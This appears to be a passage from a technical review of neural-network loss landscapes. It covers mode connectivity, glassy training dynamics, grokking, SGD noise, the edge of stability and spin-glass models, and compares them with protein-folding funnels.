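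Many such paths exist. Two searches for a path between the same two VGG-16 networks, which were 50 units apart, started at the same midpoint but placed their bends 29.6 units from each other. Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found low-loss regions of several dimensions that connect many independently trained networks (*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, 2021).

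### Matching hidden units

Part of the barrier on a straight line comes from the order of the hidden units. A network with one input x and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1. Swapping the units gives a network that computes the same function. But halfway between the two networks, both input weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x. If we reorder the second network's units to match the first, the two networks are identical and there is no barrier between them.

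Separately trained networks are not exact copies, so reordering their units can only line up similar ones. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a conjecture that, after a suitable reordering, a low-loss straight line joins most pairs of SGD solutions. If so, a network's solutions would form one low-loss region and its reordered copies. Even the digit network has about 10^129 orderings, too many to try, so programs pair units that have similar weights or respond similarly to the same inputs, or they search directly for an order that lowers the loss at the midpoint of the line.

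The conjecture has not been confirmed for every network tested. Yunis (2026), reviewing earlier work in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that matching succeeds for wide networks but not for ResNets of standard width. The ResNet solutions may really differ, or the programs may just have missed the right order.

Networks that share the early part of their training need no matching. Yunis trained a network for a while, made copies and continued training each on differently ordered data. If the copies separated late enough, which was often before the loss had halved, mixtures of their final weights had lower training loss than the copies. The copies got different training examples right, so they had not all learned the same function. A run therefore seems to settle into one low-loss region early, but that region contains many solutions.

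Transformers, the networks behind language models, have other symmetries besides the reordering of their units. Their attention layers, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, depend on the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, just as doubling w_1 and halving w_2 leaves w_1 w_2 unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounts for both kinds of symmetry and finds straight lines with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models, and between transformers that classify images. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a general pattern in which straight lines between the raw weights usually don't keep the loss low, but often do after researchers account for symmetries. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so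 the result may not hold for today's largest models.

Very wide networks can have low-loss straight lines between them even without matching. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* suggests this may be because two wide networks use almost separate directions in each layer, so their average behaves like an ensemble, combining both networks' answers. If so, the low barrier comes from spare room in the layers and doesn't show that both networks found the same solution.

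### Star-shaped sets of solutions

For one very simple network, physicists have calculated how solutions connect. Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Star-Shaped Space of Solutions of the Spherical Negative Perceptron*, consider a single unit with N weights and no hidden units, so there is nothing to reorder. The weights w lie on a sphere of fixed radius √N. For each random pattern x in the training set, they must satisfy

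w · x ≥ κ√N

where w · x is the sum of the weights multiplied by the inputs, and κ is the required margin. If κ is negative, each pattern rules out a cap smaller than half the sphere. The shortest route between two permitted points can then pass through a forbidden cap, which makes the problem non-convex.

With κ = −0.5 and one pattern per weight, the shortest route between two typical solutions passes through weights that violate some of the conditions. But a few rare, robust solutions satisfy every condition by more than the required margin, at above about −0.17. For almost every typical solution, the shortest route to each of these robust solutions violates no conditions. Two typical solutions can therefore usually be connected through a robust one, by a path with a single bend like those of Garipov and colleagues. A set with this property is called star-shaped. The set that Zambon and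 colleagues calculated for a network with a hidden layer is also star-shaped.

Every solution in the set has zero error, so the centre of the star is no lower than the rest, only better connected and more robust. Annesi and colleagues found numerically that SGD with the usual classification loss reaches a well-connected part of the set, where direct routes between solutions from separate runs cross no barrier. The perceptron algorithm, an older training rule, found less robust solutions, which lost their direct routes to the centre at fewer patterns per weight. With enough patterns per weight, SGD's solutions were also cut off from the centre.

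### Two optimizers on one landscape

If some solutions are better connected than others, the training method should affect the barriers between the networks it finds. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD, using batches of 64 images, with a quasi-Newton method on MNIST digits. The quasi-Newton method uses all the training images at each step, estimates from recent gradients how the landscape curves, and then searches along the chosen direction for the best step size.

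They used the digit network with 42,200 weights, LeNet, an LSTM that processes an image as a sequence, and an autoencoder, which is trained to compress and reconstruct images. For each architecture and optimizer, they trained from 75 random starts and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. From each run they saved the weights with the lowest training loss and, separately, those with the lowest test loss.

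Yu and Morozov chose 300 random pairs of networks from each set of 48 and searched for a low-loss path between the two networks in each pair. Each path was a straight line plus ten sine waves, which are zero at both ends, so the path always started and ended at the two networks. The program adjusted the waves to reduce the loss at 50 points along the path, with a small penalty for long steps between points. They then recorded the highest loss on each path.

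Paths between SGD solutions had a lower peak loss than paths between quasi-Newton solutions in three of the four architectures, all except the autoencoder. This held for both the weights with the lowest training loss and those with the lowest test loss. Peak loss here is the highest loss on the path, not the rise above its ends. This strengthens the result for the weights with the lowest training loss, because the SGD paths started from a higher loss on average and still had lower peaks.

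The quasi-Newton method reached a considerably lower training loss in every architecture. But in all except the autoencoder, its loss on new digits reached a minimum and then rose sharply as training continued. When Yu and Morozov took the weights from that minimum, the two optimizers did about equally well on new digits. The lowest points they found on the training landscape were therefore not the best networks. Unlike a protein with its native state, these networks do not have a single lowest state that is also the goal. Equivalent copies of a network do not explain this, since they all have the same test loss.

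Overfitting alone does not explain the higher barriers, however, since training the quasi-Newton networks beyond their best test loss raised the barriers between them in only two of the four architectures. The comparison also can't show which feature of SGD matters, because the quasi-Newton method differs from SGD both in using curvature and in using all the data at once. Yu and Morozov discarded the 27 runs with the highest training loss in each group, so their results cover only the more successful runs and can't be used to estimate how often training gets stuck.

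### A connected valley is not a funnel

Low-loss paths show that a network could travel from one solution to another, but not how it reaches the first one from random weights. On a flat golf course with a long, winding trench instead of a hole, a ball in the trench can roll to any other part of it without climbing, but nothing guides a ball on the flat ground toward the trench. Conversely, a landscape of separate bowls leads a ball to the bottom of some bowl from almost anywhere, although no level route joins the bottoms. Huang and Deng describe a proof that the low-loss sets of sufficiently overparameterized networks are connected, but this does not rule out a landscape like the golf course.

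A real network can have a path resembling the edge of such a golf course. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) follows low-loss paths from a local minimum to a global one in a network with only 136 weights. The loss is flat and slightly bumpy along the way, then drops suddenly near the global minimum. Gradient descent would have great difficulty following such paths, even though they have no high barrier.

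The paths are more useful for testing whether traps are shallow. They show that the barriers between good solutions of wide or deep networks are often very low, unlike those between the deep minima of a glass. But these paths nearly always connect networks that SGD had already trained successfully, so the sample would not include a high-loss trap where training had failed.

SGD won't necessarily move along a path just because it is flat. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) measured how sharply the loss curves around low-loss paths between image classifiers. The valley around these paths was wider near the trained networks than between them. Random steps push a network up the sides of the valley, and the same step raises the loss more where the valley is narrow. The gradient then pushes the network back down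 and, on average, toward the wider parts. In a simple model, the resulting barrier is proportional to the strength of the noise times the logarithm of the curvature. A protein meets a similar obstacle when its funnel narrows faster than it deepens.

To measure this push, Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks partway along a path and trained them with a version of SGD that kept them on it. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly in that direction. They returned faster with smaller batches or larger learning rates, both of which make the steps noisier. More noise therefore strengthens this confinement, whereas it helps a protein cross an energy barrier. The confinement does little harm to training, because the network is already at a good solution when it becomes confined. With ordinary SGD the networks left the path in other directions, so the experiment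 shows how strongly the noise pushes along the path but not where an unrestricted run would go.

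## Measurements of training runs in progress

Maps and paths describe the loss landscape but don't show how training moves through it. To see this, researchers record a network's weights or outputs during a run. Some have compared these records with the motion of folding proteins or cooling glasses.

### Correlated layers

Hodas and Stinis drew on Levinthal's suggestion that local interactions form quickly and determine the rest of the folding. They proposed that the layers of a network restrict one another in a similar way. If the outputs of successive layers are closely related, many weights become redundant, and training takes place on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are weights.

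They measured how closely two layers are related using mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the first layer's outputs determine which of eight equally likely patterns the last layer shows, the mutual information is 3 bits. They trained networks of various widths and depths on the MNIST digits and followed the mutual information between the first and last hidden layers. Some networks had a shortcut that added the first hidden layer's outputs to the last one's, and others had such links across every other layer (residual connections). Each step used all 60,000 training images, so sampling batches added no randomness.

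In plain networks, the mutual information rose during training. In networks with a shortcut, it started high and fell, and with residual connections it rose to a peak and then fell. The error dropped fastest while the mutual information was high, and shortcuts made training faster and more accurate. Plain networks became harder to train beyond 5 to 10 layers, and the mutual information between their first and last layers was also lower.

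From these results Hodas and Stinis estimate that mutual information (MI) shrinks the search space by a factor of about

2^(n x MI)

where n is the number of layers. They give no derivation, and the factor is small compared with the space. Their method of estimating mutual information cannot return much more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of examples, or about 15 bits for the 30,000 validation images they report. With ten layers, the factor would be at most 2^150, or about 10^45. The digit network with two-valued weights has 10^12,703 settings, so a reduction of that size would still leave about 10^12,658.

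The data do not support the explanation very well either. Mutual information describes the outputs of units, and Hodas and Stinis did not measure how many dimensions the weights moved through. A network that copies its input from layer to layer has very high mutual information even though it has learned nothing. Hodas and Stinis acknowledge that high mutual information is not necessary for accuracy, and their trained residual networks had little of it. A shortcut also carries the gradient directly to the first layer, which could speed up training whether or not the layers are correlated. Even a search confined to a few dimensions needs a slope to guide it, because a ball rolling at random on a flat golf course would take a long time to find the hole, although the course has only two dimensions.

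### A test for glassy slowing

A network that behaved like a glass would train ever more slowly and get stuck. Physicists test for this by comparing a system with itself at two times. For a network, they wait s steps, record the weights, let training run for another t steps and compute

Δ(s, t) = average over all weights of [w(s + t) − w(s)]²

A ball diffusing on level ground moves equally far in a given time no matter when the measurement begins, so Δ depends only on t. In a glass, Δ also depends on s, because an older glass moves more slowly. Physicists call this ageing. The curve for a glass typically also has a plateau, where Δ stops rising while the glass is stuck near one minimum.

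Ageing alone does not prove that there are barriers. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and a loss of w^4, which has one minimum and no barriers. The slope, 4w^3, becomes so small near the minimum that halving the weight eventually takes about three times as many steps as training has already taken.

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) applied the test to four image classifiers trained with SGD, ranging from small networks with under 100,000 weights to ResNet18, with about 20 million. For comparison, they used a simple mathematical model of a suddenly cooled glass, in which numbers interact in random groups of three.

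Training had three stages. At first the loss hardly changed. It then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so steps 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it about as much as steps 100 to 1,000. The networks aged during this stage. Once the loss was close to zero, ageing stopped. After a correction for the changing strength of the batch noise, curves with different waiting times coincided and had no plateau, as expected for weights that diffuse across a nearly level valley floor. (The ResNet18 runs were too short to show this last stage clearly.) The glass, by contrast, kept ageing and stayed well above its lowest energy. A glass with as many variables as these networks have weights would need a time exponential in that number to reach its lowest energy.

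Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that training slows down because more and more directions become flat, as in the w^4 example, and not because the network has to cross barriers. A network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units also aged, although this design should have no barriers if the layer is wide enough. These runs started from random weights and reached almost the lowest possible loss, so there was a way down from ordinary starting points. That is better evidence for an overall slope than a low-loss path between trained networks, but it covers only the routes that SGD took.

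The result changed when they cut the hidden layer to 10 units and trained the network on CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off above zero, and the displacement curves looked like those of a glass. They conjectured that training has an easy phase for overparameterized networks and a hard, glassy phase for networks with too few weights. One narrow network is weak evidence for this, and ten hidden units may be too few to reach zero loss however the network is trained. Large language models also have too few weights to fit their training data exactly, yet they train well, so having too few weights is apparently not enough to put a network in a glassy phase, if one exists.

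### Networks at a fixed temperature

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, compared neural networks more closely with structural glasses. They first trained networks with SGD to reach a low-loss region. Then they switched to the full gradient plus random kicks of equal average strength in every direction, the kind of noise that acts on a molecule at a fixed temperature. They used about 10,000 networks, each with six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, with each image reduced to ten numbers.

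They measured how long it took for a tenth of the weights to move more than a small set distance. At high temperatures this time was inversely proportional to the temperature, so halving the temperature doubled it. In a glass, the time grows far more steeply as the temperature falls, as does the time a protein with a rough energy landscape takes to escape from a trap. In networks with too few weights or with a weight penalty, the time stopped growing below a certain temperature, because the slope of the loss moved the weights more than the random kicks did. In overparameterized networks, the time stayed inversely proportional to the temperature at every temperature measured, as it would if the loss landscape were flat.

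Kerr Winter and Janssen also found no sign of caging, the temporary trapping that produces a glass's plateau. They suggest that low regions of the loss landscape are long and irregular, so they have no typical size or escape time, unlike the small, roughly round traps in a structural glass. Some behaviour was glassy, however. At low temperatures the weights split into a mobile group and a nearly motionless group. The networks with too few weights or a penalty also aged, but the overparameterized ones did not. Measurements on CIFAR-10 gave broadly similar results.

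Kerr Winter and Janssen therefore found less glassy behaviour in networks with too few weights than Baity-Jesi and colleagues did. The two studies used different losses and noise, and the earlier network had only ten hidden units, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Kerr Winter and Janssen began measuring after SGD had already lowered the loss, so their results bear on whether networks get trapped, not on whether the landscape slopes down from a random start.

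One of their preliminary results fits an easy landscape less well. Without a weight penalty, the loss could fall almost to zero once a network had more than about 0.18 weights per training example, or about 10,800 weights for MNIST. But many runs above that threshold had not reached such a low loss after 7,000 passes through the data, and the outcome depended strongly on the starting weights. Runs that end at different losses are one sign of a glass.

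### Late generalization as relaxation

Some networks fit their training examples quickly, do badly on new ones for a long time and then suddenly do well, a delay known as grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares the quick fitting of the training examples to a liquid cooling too fast to form a crystal and becoming a glass. In this picture, grokking is the glass's slow relaxation toward a more stable state.

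They trained a small transformer to compute x + y modulo 67, the remainder after dividing the sum by 67. Half of the 4,489 (67 × 67) possible pairs of numbers served as training examples. They then used a version of the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate the entropy for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. This entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that gives that combination. Estimating the entropies for this one rule took about 6,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

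At low training loss, networks that had learned the rule took up much more volume than networks that had only memorized the examples, and entropy did not dip between them. The same was true of a harder rule, x² + y. For a third rule, x³ + xy² + y, training never produced a network that worked on new pairs, and the highest-entropy states didn't work on them either.

Two further experiments fit the analogy. When Zhang and colleagues held the overall size of the weights constant, grokking largely disappeared, and the network stayed close to the highest-entropy states as its loss fell, like a liquid that cools slowly. They then built an optimizer, WanD, that adds random motion and pushes the network away from loss values it has already visited. WanD and the standard optimizer AdamW both needed about 2,000 steps to learn modular addition, but with WanD the accuracy on new pairs no longer lagged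 far behind the accuracy on training pairs. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable as the network begins to generalize, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on arithmetic.

They conclude that no barrier separates memorizing from generalizing. The map cannot fully establish this, because it sorts networks by only two quantities. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the two-weight network with loss (w_1 w_2 − 1)² would fall on the same point of such a map, even though the loss rises between them. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) objects that the entropy analysis does not directly describe the motion, and attributes the delay to weak gradients. Two rival accounts do involve barriers. Rubin and colleagues found separate free-energy minima for the two kinds of solution in other small networks, though Zhang and colleagues dispute their conclusion. *Noise-Driven Escape from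 Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay to the time it takes noise to free a network from a temporary state.

Whichever account is right, we can learn little from grokking about the slope from random weights to a low loss, because the training loss is already close to zero when the delay begins. But grokking does reveal a difference from proteins. Entropy draws a protein away from its native state, whereas in these arithmetic networks it favours the useful solutions, which have nearly the same training loss as the useless ones.

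### Noise without a single temperature

Random kicks from the surrounding water are equally strong in every direction, and the temperature sets their strength. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature h, the variance of a molecule's position is kT/h. Molecules therefore wander further in flatter directions, and doubling the width of the valley quadruples the variance.

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found the opposite for SGD. Their main example, like the digit network, has two hidden layers of 50 units each. They recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers over ten passes through the data, after the loss had nearly levelled off. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the weights varied most, the direction at right angles to it with the next most variation, and so on. Along each direction they measured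 the width of the valley, defined as the distance between the two points where the loss is e (about 2.7) times its minimum.

The variance fell roughly as the fourth power of the width, so doubling the width divided the variance by about 16. Under the formula kT/h, doubling the width would have multiplied the variance by 4. The formula would fit only if a direction twice as wide had a temperature about 64 times lower.

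Feng and Tu's explanation is that each batch has its own loss landscape, and differences among the slopes of these landscapes create the noise. Where the landscape is flat, the slopes are all small, so their differences are small too. Suppose one weight multiplies inputs ten times as large as those of another weight. The loss then curves 100 times as sharply along the first weight. The gradient for each example is ten times as large, so the variance of the noise is also 100 times as large. The stronger noise and the stronger pull back toward the minimum cancel out, and both weights end up with about the same variance.

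The usual theory of SGD also predicts equal variance when learning rates are small. In *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kühn and Rosenow (2023) found equal variance in sharply curved directions. They argue that principal component analysis produced artefacts in Feng and Tu's data, and they measured variance along the directions of greatest curvature instead. Below a certain curvature, the variance was smaller and proportional to the curvature. In those directions, doubling the width would divide the variance by 4, not 16.

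They trace the smaller variance to the order of the examples. SGD usually goes through every example once before repeating any, so if the weights hardly move, the noise adds up to zero over each pass. For example, if two batches have slopes of 3 and 1, the average is 2 and the noise is +1 followed by −1. The noise mostly cancels along flat directions, where the weights respond slowly, but along sharp directions the slope pulls the weights back before the opposite noise arrives. In the classifier LeNet, this effect reduced the expected fluctuations of the loss over the 5,000 sharpest directions by 62 percent, compared with the fluctuations expected under equal variance.

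The exact relation is therefore in dispute, but neither study found the thermal rule. This matters for any comparison with proteins, because chemists use kT to calculate the chance of crossing a barrier from its height. Two conformations with equal energy are equally likely at a fixed temperature, but two settings of the weights with equal loss need not be equally likely under SGD, because the noise around them can differ. Without a single temperature, we also can't say whether training is above or below a glass temperature. Feng and Tu regard the uneven noise as an advantage, since it pushes networks out of narrow valleys and weakens in wide ones. If they are right, the noise guides training in a way that a map of the loss doesn't show. But they measured it near the end of training, so it is not evidence that the loss itself slopes toward a solution from far away.

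### Steps that are too large for the valley

The size of the steps also determines where gradient descent can stop. In a bowl with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and h is 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but still gets closer. If h is 21, the factor is −1.1 and each step lands further away. The limit is h = 2/η, which is 20 here.

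Ly and Gong (2025) explain in *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes* that when neural networks train with full gradient descent, the sharpest curvature tends to hover at this limit, 2/η, or slightly above it. Researchers call this the edge of stability. In a perfect bowl, curvature above the limit would make the loss grow without end, so the landscape must differ from a bowl in a way that prevents this.

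The two-weight network illustrates how this can happen. Its solutions lie on the curve w_1 w_2 = 1, and the sharpest curvature at a solution is 2(w_1² + w_2²), which is 4 at (1, 1) but about 32 at (4, 0.25). Suppose gradient descent starts near the second solution, at (4, 0.26), with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss there is only 0.0016, but each step overshoots further than the last, and after seven steps the loss has risen to 33. The eighth step lands at about (0.64, 1.33), and the weights then settle near (0.73, 1.38). They have reached a much flatter solution, with a curvature of about 4.8, without following the valley between the two.

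Gradient descent can therefore leave a trap with high walls if the trap is too narrow for its steps. A protein leaves a trap when heat carries it over the barrier, so its escape depends on the barrier's height. A map that records only barrier heights will miss gradient descent's way out. The loss can also rise for short stretches while falling steadily over many steps. The edge of stability limits which minima can hold a network, but it doesn't determine whether the landscape beyond them slopes down to a solution.

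### How many directions training uses

Hodas and Stinis had suggested that training takes place in few dimensions, and Feng and Tu's recordings seem consistent with this. The first principal component was a slow, steady drift. The next 34 of the 2,500 directions contained about 90 percent of the remaining variance.

But principal component analysis finds a few dominant directions even in a purely random walk, which has no preferred direction. In a long random walk through thousands of dimensions, the variance of the k-th component falls off as 1/k², so the 34 components after the first contain about 96 percent of the variance that remains when the first is removed. Feng and Tu describe the motion in all but the first direction as a random walk, so their figure is not much evidence that the landscape confines training.

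Another argument that training uses few dimensions is based on curvature. In a trained network, the loss typically curves sharply in a small number of directions and hardly at all in the rest. According to Huang and Deng, experiments and proofs indicate that SGD's path aligns preferentially with the sharp directions. This alignment alone doesn't show that training takes place only in those directions.

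The stretched bowl shows why that may not follow. If one direction has curvature 1,000 and another has curvature 1, and descent starts at distance 1 from the bottom in both, the gradient is 1,000 in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one, so it points almost exactly along the steep direction. With a learning rate of 0.002, the largest that does not make the steps grow, the steep coordinate flips between 1 and −1 forever. The shallow coordinate shrinks by 0.2 percent per step, to about 0.14 after 1,000 steps. All the progress has come from the direction that contributes one millionth of the gradient's squared length, and deleting the steep part of every step would not slow it. At the edge of stability, then, most of a network's motion could be back and forth in a few sharp directions while it learns in the others.

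The evidence is stronger for a network's outputs. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao and colleagues (2023) tracked the probability that each network assigned to each class for every example. That is N × (C − 1) independent numbers for N examples and C classes, or roughly a million to a hundred million in their experiments. Networks of different designs and sizes, trained with different optimizers and from different kinds of starting weights, all moved along the same low-dimensional surface.

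Some of this similarity is expected, because untrained networks usually give every class a similar probability and successful ones end near the correct labels. The surface they share in between is still striking, and it resembles a folding route that many molecules follow. The correct labels also give prediction space a single goal, which weight space lacks. But a path through a few dimensions of prediction space can correspond to very different paths through weight space, where even copies of one network with reordered neurons lie far apart.

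The usual classification loss is a convex function of the predicted probabilities, so in prediction space it slopes toward the correct labels from every point. This slope comes from the loss, not the network, and exists even for a network that nobody can train. Training changes the predictions only through the weights, and the difficulty is whether a small change in the weights can move the predictions in the right direction.

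### Roughness that might help

Ly and Gong describe a landscape almost opposite to a funnel. They model it as a multifractal, a surface with detail at many scales that is rougher in some places than in others. An exponent H between 0 and 1 describes the roughness at each point. Within a small distance d, the loss can change by roughly d^H, so a lower H means a rougher surface. In their main example, H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so within a distance of 0.01 the loss can change by about 0.25 at the roughest points and 0.04 at the smoothest.

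That example has only two dimensions, which makes it possible to find all the minima. Flat minima were more common in smooth regions, where they formed clusters with low barriers between them. In one cluster, every minimum had a loss between 0.337 and 0.498, while the loss over the whole landscape ranged from 0 to 3.2. Their theory predicts that gradient descent drifts toward such smooth regions, and Ly and Gong conclude that a complicated landscape makes optimization easier. In protein folding theory, by contrast, a rougher landscape slows folding.

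They looked for the same pattern in VGG-16 as it trained on CIFAR-10. At different points in the run, they measured the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the current weights, taken in random directions. After 20 passes through the data, the network lay in a low region that appeared smoother than its surroundings. The slices became smoother as training went on, but changed little after about the time accuracy stopped improving.

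The slices are consistent with a drift toward smooth regions, but they are centered on points the network reached, so they show only the landscape near its path. They also cover only two directions out of millions. The fractal description can hold only down to some smallest scale, because an ordinary network's loss has a well-defined gradient almost everywhere, which gradient descent needs.

Ly and Gong generate the model's landscape at random from a chosen pattern of roughness, without building in a solution or a slope toward one. The smooth cluster they examine is not at the lowest loss. If real networks behave like the model, gradient descent finds smooth regions where the loss is low enough and many minima are about equally good. That could explain why it rarely stops at a bad minimum, but a protein's funnel leads to one particular state because that state has the lowest free energy.

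## Mathematical models and proofs

Before Ly and Gong, other researchers had also replaced a network's loss with a random function that is easier to analyse. The best-known model of this kind represents the loss as the energy of a spin glass. Separate work proves directly that gradient descent succeeds in networks with enough weights. The two approaches explain easy training differently, and neither relies on a protein-style funnel.

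### The loss as a random energy function

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) write the output of a single-output ReLU network as a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input through one unit in every hidden layer to the output. If all the units on a path are on, the path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it. Otherwise it contributes nothing. With a single output, the digit network would have 784 x 50 x 50 = 1,960,000 paths, each with three weights.

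Turning this sum into a spin glass requires several strong assumptions. The input on every path must be an independent random number, although 2,500 of the digit network's paths start from each pixel. Paths must switch on and off at random, regardless of the input. A small number Λ of distinct weights must be able to replace the full set, with every product of these weights occurring equally often and the sum of their squares fixed. Λ is the H-th root of the number of paths, where H is the number of layers of weights, so the one-output digit network's 41,750 weights are reduced to about 125. The model also describes the loss on one random input, not the average over a training set.

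Apart from constants, the loss is then

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) x sum of X_ij...k w_i w_j ... w_k

The sum runs over every ordered choice of H weights, and each X is an independent random number. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose critical points (points with zero slope) mathematicians had already counted. When Λ is large, nearly all the minima lie in a band just above the lowest energy. The top of the band is at −ΛE, with

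E = 2√((H − 1)/H)

For three layers of weights, the top of the band is at −1.633Λ, and the lowest energy, calculated from the formula for the number of minima, is about −1.657Λ. A random setting of the weights has an energy near zero, so a descent that starts there and stops at the top of the band has gone 98.5 percent of the way down. With ten layers, it has gone about 89 percent.

In this model, training works because there are exponentially many minima and nearly all of them are about equally good. Choromanska and colleagues only conjecture that SGD reaches the band. To test this, they trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The larger the networks, the less their test losses differed, and simulated spin glasses followed the same trend. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden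 units to 0.41 with 500, so searching for the lowest training loss would have brought little benefit.

The landscape in this model is glassy rather than funnel-shaped. The barrier between an ordinary minimum and the lowest one grows in proportion to Λ, and crossing it takes an exponentially long time. Getting stuck in an ordinary minimum does little harm only because the search doesn't need to reach the lowest one. Real networks seem to do better. Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared image classifiers with a glass of essentially this type and found that the classifiers with enough weights reached almost the lowest possible loss, while the glass did not.

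The assumptions have not held up well either. Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called them possibly unrealistic and asked whether anyone could remove some of them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU units but still called the original assumptions very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer derives spin glasses from networks and just uses them as convenient landscapes for studying gradient descent. Huang and Deng (2026) wrote that the main assumptions remain unverified for practical networks.

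### Depth in the spin-glass model

Becker and colleagues used the same model, with random labels, to ask why deep networks train better than shallow ones. They give the number of critical points as

((H − 1)^Λ − 1)/(H − 2)

If the number of weights stays the same, adding layers makes each layer narrower, so H rises while Λ falls. For a million weights, the formula gives about 10^213 critical points with two hidden layers, 10^319 with seven and 10^198 with a hundred. The number therefore rises with depth up to about seven hidden layers and then falls, so the conflict with the maps of Verpoort and colleagues, who found more minima in deeper networks, may be smaller than it looked. The count includes solutions whose weights are complex numbers. By the formulas that Choromanska and colleagues use, the average number of real critical points is only about the square root of that count.

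Becker and colleagues also predict that minima lie closer together in deeper networks. In their model, lower minima are narrower and so harder to find, whereas in many clusters of atoms lower minima have wider basins. Depth weakens the model's link between low loss and narrowness. Experiments on ten small data sets agreed with both predictions. The networks had two or six hidden layers and 726 weights, and their critical points were too hard to count. By the formula, the deeper networks should have had more critical points, so having fewer can't explain any advantage they had.

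### A spin glass with a funnel

Martin accepts the band of minima as a result about one kind of spin glass but doubts that it fully describes networks. He bases this doubt on real glasses. As a liquid cools, its number of distinct arrangements falls and seems to approach zero, which physicists call an entropy crisis. He conjectures that a network trained for too long also runs out of arrangements and ends in a sharp valley, and he compares such landscapes to the funnels of protein folding. He first proposed this idea in 2015, calling it a "spin funnel".

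The proposal amounts to a spin glass with minimal frustration. Only the band of minima is derived, and Martin credits that result to the physicist Giorgio Parisi and later mathematicians. The entropy crisis and the funnel are conjectures that he does not derive from a network's equations.

Protein theory does offer a way to derive a funnel. *Statistical mechanics of a correlated energy landscape model for protein folding funnels* shows that a rough random landscape becomes a funnel if one chosen state has a particularly low energy, because similar states have similar energies. The same step works in the spin-glass model. Suppose that one setting of the weights has energy −ΛE, and let q be the cosine similarity between it and another setting. The average energy of the other setting is then

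−ΛE q^H

This average energy slopes toward the chosen setting wherever q is above zero. But two random directions in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so a random start has a q of only about 1/√Λ. Suppose H = 3, Λ = 125, and the chosen state has an energy of about −414, twice as deep as the ordinary lowest energy. At a typical random start, the funnel lowers the average energy by about 0.3, while the random bumps are about 11 high, so descent would follow the bumps. A single very deep state therefore does not guide training from a random start in this model.

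Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a different objection to the spin-glass model. The band of minima depends on drawing the numbers X from a bell curve. If the numbers come from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few values are enormous, the minima no longer gather near the lowest one. Martin and Mahoney found heavy tails in the weight matrices of trained networks. In a small image classifier, the matrices looked random after training with batches of 250 or more and became nearly heavy-tailed with batches of 2. They therefore expect well-trained networks to have a "ruggedly convex" landscape, which would be close to a funnel.

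This inference has a gap, because heavy tails in trained weights don't show that the numbers X have heavy tails. In the spin-glass model, these numbers come from the data and determine the landscape, while the weights specify a position on it. Heavy tails in trained weights therefore describe the positions where training ended.

### Saddle points in high dimension

A more general argument does not depend on a model of the network. A point with zero slope is a minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction. If a coin flip decided whether the loss curved upward or downward in each direction, the chance of it curving upward in all of them in the digit network would be 1 in 2^42,200, or about 10^−12,703. For random curvatures the chance is even smaller, because they are not independent. With two directions it is about 15 percent, compared with 25 percent for two coin flips.

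The curvatures at a critical point also depend on its energy. In the spin-glass model with H = 3, they are spread between 3E − 4.9 and 3E + 4.9 when the energy is −ΛE. At energy zero, half of them are negative. They are all positive only when E is above 1.633, which is the top of the band. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, review similar results for other random functions. In all of them, a critical point far above the lowest level is almost certainly a saddle point.

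They tested this on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found critical points using Newton's method, which converges to saddle points as well as minima. As predicted, points with a higher loss had a larger share of downhill directions. However, the curvatures did not have the predicted distribution, and many were close to zero.

The argument depends heavily on randomness, because in a function that isn't random, saddle points can vastly outnumber minima without making poor minima rare. Consider a function of 100 weights that is a sum of 100 separate terms, one for each weight. Each term has a good valley at height 0, an equally wide bad valley at height 1 and a hump between them. The whole function has 3^100 critical points, of which 2^100, or about one in 4 x 10^17, are minima. Gradient descent from a random start ends with about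 half the weights in their bad valleys, at a height of around 50, and its chance of reaching height 0 is about one in 10^30.

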